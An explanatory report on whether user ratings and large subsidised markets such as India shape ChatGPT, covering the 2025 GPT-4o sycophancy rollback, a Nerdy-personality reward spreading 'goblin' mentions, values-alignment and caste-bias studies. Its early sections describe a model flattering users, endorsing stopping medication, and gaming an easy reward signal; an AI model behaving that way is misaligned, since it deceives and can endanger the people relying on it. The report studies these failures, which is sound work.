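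The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* mentions a more dangerous case, in which ChatGPT reportedly endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

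The users whose reactions favoured the update may have been quite different people from those who helped to end it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the A/B testers liked HH and that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it. OpenAI also watched usage and other feedback that weekend, so public complaints were not its only evidence. Still, a student in Nagpur who presses thumbs up influences the company in a different way from a programmer in San Francisco who complains on X, and a free plan in India mostly adds users like the student.

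### How ratings could have led to flattery

An ordinary reward model learns from choices between two answers, but a thumbs rating applies to only one. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict the thumbs themselves. The simplest version would give each answer a score r such that

P(thumbs up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

If 80% of the ratings for some kind of answer are thumbs up, its score settles at ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, suspects this reward was too easy to earn. He argues that when training uses several rewards, the model improves on whichever is simplest, and praising a business plan is simpler than finding its flaw.

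The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have "tipped the scales". An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. A candid answer starts with a reward 0.24 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.10. The last column assumes that the starting model gives both answers equally often and that β, the penalty for departing from that model, is 0.1.

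| Changes included | Candid answer's lead | How often the flattering answer appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 8% |
| Any one | 0.14 | 20% |
| Any two | 0.04 | 40% |
| All three | −0.06 | 65% |

A team that tested each change separately would find the model still candid four times out of five. A shift in the user mix could be another small change like these. If new users were slightly fonder of praise than existing ones, their ratings might make no visible difference in one update and a large difference in the next, depending on what else the company changed.

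In a comment that Lambert quotes, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, said sycophancy probably also arises when the same person writes the request and rates the answer. When ChatGPT flatters a user, that user can give the answer a thumbs up, whereas hired raters usually judge answers to requests that somebody else chose.

People in many countries may well share this weakness for flattery, since training on PRISM's multinational ratings also made models more flattering. If so, we would learn little about national differences from the update, even if OpenAI had published the ratings by country.

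### How sure OpenAI was of the cause

OpenAI stated as fact that the update added an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that the tests before release looked good, and that staff overrode the testers' doubts. It gave only an "early assessment" of the cause, which was that several changes had combined to produce the flattery. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

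Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported a firmer conclusion from staff who examined HH, who found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But neither of OpenAI's accounts compares the released model with one trained without the thumbs signal, which would have directly measured how much difference the ratings made.

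The ratings seem to have been only part of the cause. OpenAI called the version it restored more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained at the time about "the last couple of" updates. The restored version dated from March, so if the thumbs signal was new in HH, it can't explain the flattery in that earlier version.

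It isn't entirely clear how new the signal was. In its first account, OpenAI said it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took the second account to mean that the company had never used them as an additional reward before. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, such as to choose which conversations to learn from.

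User ratings very probably helped change a model that hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI could undo the change in about a day once it decided to, and it decided quickly because the flattery was so blatant. A slight increase in deference to managers would prompt few jokes on social media, and OpenAI might not notice it.

### A reward for one personality

One of OpenAI's remedies was to let people choose among several personalities for ChatGPT. In its first account, OpenAI said no single default could suit all 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context". A reward meant for one of these personalities, Nerdy, later changed the model's answers to people who hadn't chosen it.

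The first sign was that ChatGPT began mentioning goblins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, while "gremlin" became 52% more common. The model mostly used the words as metaphors, and the increase didn't alarm staff. After GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions each as ChatGPT's other responses.

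OpenAI traced the habit in several steps:

1. It had designed a reward signal to encourage Nerdy's playful style and applied it only when the model was using that personality.
2. Staff used the coding agent Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creatures higher.
3. They then tracked the words over the course of training. As mentions grew under the Nerdy instructions, they grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions.
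4. Some answers containing the words ended up among the worked examples for later training. OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5, along with a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

Even if mentions grew by the same proportion everywhere, they would remain much more common in Nerdy answers. If they rose from 10 to 30 per 1,000 Nerdy answers, and other answers contained 1/78 as many, the rate in other answers would rise only from about 0.13 to 0.38 per 1,000. Most GPT-5.4 users would rarely have seen a goblin mentioned. The recycled examples probably mattered more in the long run, because the creatures appeared more often in GPT-5.5's answers than in GPT-5.4's answers outside Nerdy, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5.

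OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5, so it also added an instruction to Codex to suppress the words.

### What the goblins imply about one country's ratings

The Nerdy personality came with its own written instructions, so the model had an explicit sign of when the reward applied, and the habit spread anyway. A request in English from Delhi may contain no such sign. If a company rewarded a more deferential style only in conversations with Indian users, it couldn't assume the style would stay in those conversations. The recycled examples also suggest that the style could persist after many of the subscribers who had encouraged it had left, because deferential answers from one version might become worked examples for the next.

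Training can also carry over from one language to another. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) reports that training a small 23-language model on English preference data alone improved its answers in other languages. Adding a few more languages to the preference data helped further, with win rates of up to 54.9% in languages missing from that data. This is a modest gain in general quality, and it doesn't show whether a taste particular to one country would spread the same way.

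The goblin case is an imperfect guide to training on user ratings for two reasons. First, OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward and doesn't mention user ratings as a source of the habit. A reward of that kind applies the same standard to every answer, while users are inconsistent and rate few answers. Second, OpenAI describes no reward that discouraged goblins in ordinary answers. If raters in Pune favoured deference, raters in Ohio who disliked it would rate it down, and the model might learn to respond differently to the two groups or might follow the majority.

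An apologetic tone would also be harder for a company to detect and remove than the word "goblin". Staff can search for "goblin", filter it out and count how often it appears each week, but no single word identifies an apologetic tone.

### The story about Croatian

*Lost in Translation*, a blog post from about 2025 by the translation company Ciklopea, repeats "a popular story from the AI community" that GPT "stopped speaking Croatian" because Croatian users gave thumbs down to too many answers, which unintentionally trained it not to use the language. If true, this would be the one direct case of a country's ratings changing ChatGPT, but the story is unverified. The post names no source, date or model version, and gives no figures on ratings.

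It is at least technically possible for training on user ratings to teach a chatbot to answer Croatian questions in English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users approve of 60% of the answers they rate in Croatian and 80% of those in English. Under the formula for thumbs ratings, Croatian answers score about 0.41 and English ones 1.39. Almost all ratings of Croatian text come from people who read Croatian, so the reward model has little data on how they react to answers in English. It might score English answers higher even when the question is in Croatian. Training would then reward the chatbot for answering in English, although the person who asked would probably like that even less than an answer in Croatian.

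Comparisons would largely prevent this mistake, because a Croatian user who saw one answer in each language could choose the Croatian one.

Other faults can produce similar symptoms. Ciklopea describes chatbots mixing Croatian with neighbouring languages and switching to Cyrillic mid-sentence, which it attributes to scarce data and the similarity of the languages. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) reports that ChatGPT began producing nonsense in February 2024 because of a software bug in the step that selects words. That bug was unrelated to ratings. A user in Zagreb who suddenly received English or gibberish could not have told which of these causes was responsible.

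Even if the story were confirmed, it would be evidence of a narrower effect than the one at issue with India's free plans. Croatian users' ratings would have made the chatbot worse for people who write in Croatian, but nothing in the story suggests that those ratings changed the answers given to people who write in other languages, such as English.

### OpenAI's use of feedback since 2025

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try updates before release, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. These changes give staff more power to overrule users' immediate reactions. They would make it harder for new users anywhere to change the model's behaviour by accident, as long as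 OpenAI has a test for that behaviour.

Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI didn't promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. He quotes Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, who argues that a reward signal should never come from users, because a model trained on one will learn to manipulate them. OpenAI defends the ratings on the grounds that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Shear's rule would remove the cause of the flattery, but it would also discard complaints from people whose languages and circumstances the company's hired raters may not know.

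Usage figures also remained important. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less, and some found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company that judges its models partly by how many people return is responding to users' preferences even if it ignores their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and countries with many users have the largest effect on how many return.

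In early 2026 OpenAI described a way to use conversations that relies less on users' approval. The AI judges in Sheahan's account, which check for users whose mood has worsened, cover millions of conversations in several languages. Their analysis of the text alone showed that GPT-5's problems involved tone more often than GPT-4o's did, as users had complained. It also detected a habit of ending message after message with the same offer of further help. Only the repetition was annoying, so ratings of single answers could easily have missed it.

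The judges could miss flattery, though, because it may improve a user's mood. Sheahan also doesn't break the results down by country, so it's unclear whether the complaints about tone came equally from India and the United States.

OpenAI was still working on the problem in October 2026, when the Hungarian technology outlet PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that the company was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. None of these accounts states whether thumbs ratings are still a reward signal or, if so, how much they count.

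## Whether models have moved toward users in subsidised countries

Developers can train a model towards one country's values without much data. It is unknown whether ChatGPT or Gemini has moved towards Indian users since the giveaways began. No known study has asked versions from before and after November 2025 the same values questions in English and in Indian languages. There is better evidence that a large market can influence a company's product decisions. OpenAI has built a test of Indian languages and culture, and it credits Indian learners with inspiring one of ChatGPT's features.

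### Training a model on one country's values

In July 2026 Agarwal and colleagues used their PLURAL dataset to test how far training could move a model towards a particular country. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept questions about how people ought to live, such as whether children should be obedient, and dropped questions about facts or personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services. They picked 100 people from each of 20 countries to match each country's mix of sex, age and education.

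A chatbot can't learn much from ticked boxes, so the researchers had language models turn each person's answers into preference data:

1. A model read the person's demographic details and their answers to a group of related questions.
2. It invented five requests for advice that this person might make, each with one answer that fitted their values and one that opposed them. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred answer advises against it.
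3. A model then expanded both answers to the length of an ordinary chatbot reply without changing the position they took.

The researchers trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used direct preference optimisation to train each version on 17,000 to 19,000 comparisons from its country.

To check the result they used a different survey, GLOBE, which had scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions by questioning more than 17,300 middle managers. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, 100 for each dimension, and GPT-5 Mini scored every answer from 1 to 7. A model's distance from a country is

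distance = average over the nine dimensions of |model's mean score − country's score|

Training reduced this distance for all five countries, least for Japan (15.7%) and most for India (27.7%). The researchers also ran extra tests on India.

| Training data for the Indian version | Distance from India's profile | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1.304 | |
| 5,000 comparisons based on invented Indian characters | 1.213 | −7.0% |
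| 5,000 PLURAL comparisons | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All the Indian PLURAL comparisons | 0.943 | −27.7% |

Training on real ratings had a smaller effect than training on PLURAL. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the same model on choices by Indian raters in the Community Alignment dataset, it moved only moderately towards India's profile, although this training set was three times as large as PLURAL's. Training on Brazilian raters' choices produced no such movement towards Brazil's profile.

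This result is the most relevant to the free plans, because a company's feedback pool also consists of choices by real people, who may pick an answer because it is clearer or shorter, whatever values it expresses. In PLURAL, the two answers always differed in values, and the choice always followed the person's survey answers. PLURAL may also have had an advantage because the test measured only values.

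Evaluators in India also noticed the difference. Agarwal and colleagues showed 31 people there pairs of answers and asked which was more typical of values commonly held in the country. They chose the PLURAL model over the original with a probability of 0.72. Another 37 people chose it over the model trained on Community Alignment with a probability of 0.62. When asked about planning a family reunion, a baseline model suggested setting a recurring date, while the PLURAL model suggested a WhatsApp group, which one evaluator called "quintessentially Indian".

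The 0.72 figure probably overstates what people would notice in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. Most of the Indian evaluators were also men under 30. More importantly, people who consider an answer typical of India may not prefer it. One Japanese evaluator described a society that values harmony and then expressed a personal preference for individuality. A student in Bengaluru could likewise recognise an answer as very Indian and still give it a thumbs down.

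### How far this is from a giveaway

The five trained models ended up much more alike than the five countries are. The average distance between two countries' GLOBE profiles was 0.494, but between two trained models it was only 0.089, so training kept about 18% of the variation between countries. Training on the preferred answers alone, as worked examples, kept up to 30%.

Some of India's 27.7% may therefore reflect a move towards values common to many countries rather than towards India in particular. Agarwal and colleagues chose Brazil for further tests partly because it lies further than India from the global average, so a model could not succeed there just by becoming more average. Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba moved 6.7% and 6.0% closer to Brazil's profile. The researchers had not adjusted the training settings for these models, so better results may be possible.

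Averaged over the five countries, the models barely moved on gender equality, and they moved further from the countries' values on humane orientation (roughly, how much a society rewards kindness and generosity). Agarwal and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training kept the gender scores from changing, since matching some countries would mean endorsing unequal rights to work. If so, a company's existing rules can prevent a model from learning a country's preferences even when it is later trained only on those preferences.

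A free subscription creates very different conditions from this experiment. The researchers chose the country, made sure that every pair of answers differed in values, and included no raters from other countries who might pull the model the other way. By the earlier estimate, the growth in India beyond the rate elsewhere amounted to a little under 5% of ChatGPT's users. Training on Indian data alone moved the Indian version by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. If the effect shrank in proportion to the newcomers' share of the data, a 5% share would give a shift of about 0.02. Real training isn't proportional, and a preference near its tipping point could move much more than that, but any effect of the free plans is likely to be small.

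A company that wanted its model to suit Indians wouldn't need millions of subscribers. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a simple classifier on 500 labelled comparisons, using a small model's internal activity as it read each answer. The classifier then labelled up to 50,000 other pairs of answers, and a model trained on those did better than one trained directly on the 500. On one noisy dataset the classifier matched people's choices only 57.7% of the time, but human annotators agree with one another on only about 63% of that data. These training experiments used general-purpose English data, so the method might work less well for a national group. If it carries over, recruiting a few hundred people in India would be a far cheaper way to learn Indian preferences than giving the whole country a free year.

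### Values tests on released models

In 2024, Tao and colleagues ran the best-known test of whose values ChatGPT expresses. They asked five GPT models ten survey questions about subjects such as trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. They then mapped the answers on the same two dimensions that Zhang and colleagues used, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression. On this map, the models were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

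Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test on 12 models. Two refused to answer some questions, and the other ten were all in the self-expression half of the map. GPT-4o's position was (3.66, 0.18), close to the average of (3.35, 0.50) that Tao and colleagues had found. But the only OpenAI models in the test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both date from 2024, so their positions are not evidence about the effect of the Indian giveaway.

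Their study is more useful as a warning about measurement. They asked each question with 30 different introductions, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent ("an average human being", "a typical person" and so on). Changing only the tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, though it moved another by just 0.1. For each model and question they calculated

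noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across introductions) ÷ spread across models

A ratio above 1 means that a single test can't reliably distinguish the model from the others. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations, and for six of the ten questions when the model was GPT-4o.

GPT-4o and the 2024 average are about 0.45 units apart. A gap of that size between two versions of ChatGPT could easily be noise if each question was asked only once. A before-and-after test could be more reliable if it gave both versions the same 30 introductions and compared their answers under each one, because any effect of wording that the versions share would cancel out.

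One model from after November 2025 is GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, an unhappy marriage and a disagreement with a manager. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and the paper compared the scores with survey answers from ten countries. For India, the three models' advice was on average 0.82 points more individualist than the survey answers.

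The exact size of that gap is doubtful. The two models' scores agreed only moderately, and the survey questions matched the dilemmas loosely. For example, the study compares advice about an arranged marriage with people's attitudes to divorce. The study still suggests that GPT-5.4's advice had not become especially Indian four months into the free year. But four months may be too short for new users' feedback to affect a released model, and nobody gave the same dilemmas to an earlier GPT.

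In one dilemma, which resembles the message to the manager, a user claimed to know a better solution than the boss's, and all three models tended to advise caution. Jeripity Venkata suspects that they learned this from workplace guides and management forums. If ChatGPT's messages to managers became more apologetic, Indian users would therefore be only one possible reason. The model could also learn to write that way from American human-resources departments.

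OpenAI has run before-and-after comparisons on other subjects. In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* reported that OpenAI had found 30% less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. Independent researchers have been slower to follow models over time. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tests how models behave under pressure, lists tracking successive releases and testing in languages other than English as future work.

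Several recent studies could serve as a baseline for later models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for instance, put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4 and three other models, with versions in Hindi for India and English for the United States.

### Why a change in ChatGPT alone would prove little

If a later version of ChatGPT gave more traditional answers than the October 2025 version, the cause could be other changes OpenAI would have made over the same period, to its training data, written rules, hired raters or methods. Comparing ChatGPT with chatbots that were not part of the giveaways helps rule out causes that affected the whole industry.

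*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) is about flattery, not national values, but it shows how misleading results from a single family of models can be. It measured how a confident tag such as "right?" at the end of a question changes a model's tendency to agree. A negative score means the tag made the model agree less. In one version of the test, five of six families moved from zero or above in their oldest releases to below zero in their newest. The table compares an earlier and a later release from four of them.

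| Family | Earlier release | Later release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −16 (GPT-4.1) | −28 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | −12 |
| Claude | −12 (Opus 4.1) | −39 (Sonnet 5.5) | −27 |
| Gemini | +4 (2.5 Pro) | −9 (3.8 Flash) | −13 |
| Qwen | +16 (2.5-72B) | −5 (3.8-2.4T) | −21 |

Claude and Qwen changed more than the GPT models even though they were not part of the 2025 giveaways, so the change in GPT is weak evidence that new users in India who disliked being flattered influenced its training. A difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts Claude's change from GPT's, would suggest that the giveaway made GPT 15 points more agreeable. That estimate is no more believable than the explanation based on Indian users, because the releases differ in size and purpose, scores within a family go up and down, and OpenAI had a separate reason to train against flattery after withdrawing the GPT-4o update.

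Choosing a comparison model is also difficult when measuring changes in values. Gemini had its own giveaway, so it is not a clean comparison. If Anthropic or Alibaba copied ChatGPT's habits or trained on its output, their models would change with it, and subtracting their change from ChatGPT's would hide a real effect.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic study puts Hindi among Claude's warmest languages* (2026), Claude's answers in Hindi tend to stress warmth and care, while those in English lean towards accuracy and analysis. Before the free plans began, Zhang and colleagues had already found that some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. A Hindi answer that sounds Indian is therefore not evidence that the models have changed since.

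### Tests of caste bias

Caste might be a good subject for a before-and-after test, because it matters a great deal in India and Western companies have paid it little attention. MIT Technology Review tested OpenAI's models for caste bias in October 2025, the month before Go became free. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) opens with findings that seem to come from that test. GPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit", the name for castes long treated as untouchable. When asked who is clever, it overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin", the caste traditionally ranked highest.

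Later tests used other models and methods, so they can't be compared with that result. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an advocacy group, published an audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude in July 2026. All three models gave the most intelligent engineer in an office names associated with dominant castes, such as Amit Sharma. Grok gave the surname Valmiki to someone doing manual scavenging, the illegal practice of clearing human waste by hand. That surname belongs to communities forced into this work. Gemini removed the word "Dalit" when it polished the introduction of a man who had called himself "a Dalit researcher". The audit gives examples but no rates, and it did not include ChatGPT.

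*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) measures caste stereotyping in models' answers. Models read about a person whose caste is implied by characteristics but never named, then are asked questions that the text doesn't contain enough information to answer. A score of zero means that the model doesn't lean towards the stereotype. Models with downloadable weights averaged 0.60, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. The Gemini score dates from after Google's offer to Jio customers began, and there is no matching score from before it.

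Results also depend on the task. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) had models explain science and mathematics to students of different backgrounds. In a series of comparisons between caste groups, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and an open OpenAI model showed no statistically significant differences. So a model might explain calculus as well to a Dalit student as to any other student, and still choose a Dalit name for a sewage worker.

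Running the same tests on each new release would make versions comparable. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) describes an open set of tests that anyone could use for this, with a bias module covering caste, religion, region and ten other categories. Each item comes in two forms. In an invented example of the first, a Sharma and a Valmiki both work in an office, and the model has to choose which of them is the engineer. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage, so choosing Sharma reveals a stereotype. The second form includes who the engineer is, to check whether the model can read the passage.

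Even a clear change in caste bias would be hard to attribute to users. OpenAI might have trained the bias away after the bad publicity. Indian users might have pushed the bias in either direction, depending on who they are and whether they noticed it. No public data break down ChatGPT's users by caste. Someone who asks for a short story about an engineer and gets one called Sharma will probably rate the story without considering the surname.

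### A large market and product decisions

Users can also influence a chatbot without affecting the reward signals. A company with many customers in one country has a commercial reason to hire staff there, test its model in local languages and build features that local people want. Because this depends only on how many users the company has, a student in India who has opted out of training still adds to the country's importance as a market.

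OpenAI published a test of Indian languages and culture on 3 November 2025, the day before Go became free. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) calls India "an obvious starting point" for such tests because about a billion Indians don't use English as their main language, the country has 22 official languages, and it is ChatGPT's second-largest market. The test has 2,278 questions on ten subjects, such as food, law and religion. The questions are in 12 languages, including Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English.

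OpenAI commissioned the questions from 261 Indian experts, including journalists, scholars, a chess grandmaster and a Tamil writer who campaigns for caste equity. For each question, an expert listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. A model grades the answers, and the score is the share of available points earned.

IndQA gives Indian experts, not subscribers, influence over what OpenAI counts as a good answer. It also complicates the argument that free plans are mainly a way to obtain mixed-language data, because OpenAI got its Hinglish questions by asking experts to write them. But a company that wants to train on millions of Hinglish conversations would still need users.

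A higher score on IndQA would be weak evidence that OpenAI's models had moved towards Indian values. Most of its subjects are matters of knowledge, and a model can learn more about Odishan temples without changing how it writes to managers in Ohio. OpenAI also kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed, which can make later models look better than they are. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 1,000 questions. It fails about 500, and those become the test. On a second attempt, the same model would pass about 250 of them, so its score would rise from 0% to 50% without any improvement in the model. The real effect is smaller because many failures aren't bad luck, but it could account for part of any later model's progress.

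Study mode, in which ChatGPT takes a student through a problem in steps and asks questions along the way, is a clearer case of a feature that reached people outside India. When OpenAI (2025) announced a programme for Indian schools and universities in August 2025, it described study mode as "inspired by feedback from learners in India". If that description is accurate, Indian students helped to bring about a feature that students in other countries can also use.

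But the claim is a single sentence in an announcement aimed at India. OpenAI did not describe the feedback, how the company collected it or what else influenced the design. Students in many countries use chatbots for homework, so teachers elsewhere may have wanted the same thing.

Both examples also came before the free year of Go. By then, India had more students on ChatGPT than any other country, and OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5 had improved considerably on tests of Indian languages. The growing market was enough to attract OpenAI's attention without a subsidy. The free plan may have strengthened India's influence, since the country has now overtaken the United States in weekly users, but no feature is publicly known to have resulted from the plan.

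Influence through product decisions fits best with the view that the company decides how its model behaves, because staff chose to build study mode and commission IndQA and could have refused. Study mode also doesn't change ChatGPT's ordinary answers, since users have to turn it on.

### Suiting new users without changing the default

A chatbot that remembers its users or knows where they are can adapt to people in India without changing its default answers. If it can write an apologetic draft for a woman in Pune who once asked for respectful messages, and a blunt one for somebody in Ohio, the company has less reason to change the default when its mix of users changes.

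How well models adapt when they know only a person's country depends on the model and the test. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that naming a country moved later GPT versions closer to that country's survey answers for 71% to 81% of countries, though a Western lean remained. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, telling the small Llama model where the user was reduced its distance from the country's profile by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which could have been due to chance. Training worked much better in those experiments, but a small model may be worse than GPT-5.4 at using information about the user's location.

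The language of the request is another possible cue. Jeripity Venkata posed the same dilemma in English and in the local language, adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to both versions. Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language and Gemini's was slightly more individualist, while GPT-5.4's did not differ significantly. For ChatGPT, saying "I am from India" may therefore matter more than writing in Hindi.

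A model that adapts to a country can end up adapting to a stereotype of it. The same study found that all three models gave Japanese users more collectivist advice than Japanese survey answers would suggest, perhaps because the models had learned an outdated picture of Japan. The risk is at least as great within India, because a 20-year-old programmer in Bengaluru may not want advice suited to the national average. A memory of that programmer's past requests should be a better guide.

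Personalisation makes movement in the models harder to detect. Jeripity Venkata sent every dilemma as a fresh request with no earlier conversation, which is the right way to measure a model's default behaviour. But a test like that would find no change even if ChatGPT's responses had adapted to the saved preferences of millions of Indian users, who could then reasonably feel that the chatbot had come to suit them.

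Personalised answers could also change the default indirectly. Suppose the woman in Pune gives her apologetic draft a thumbs up. If the company trains on that rating together with her saved preference, the model learns to follow saved preferences. If the company removes the preference first, perhaps to protect her privacy, the model learns only that an apologetic message to a manager got a good rating, and it may start writing more of them for people who never asked for one. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have not published enough about their training to show which happens.
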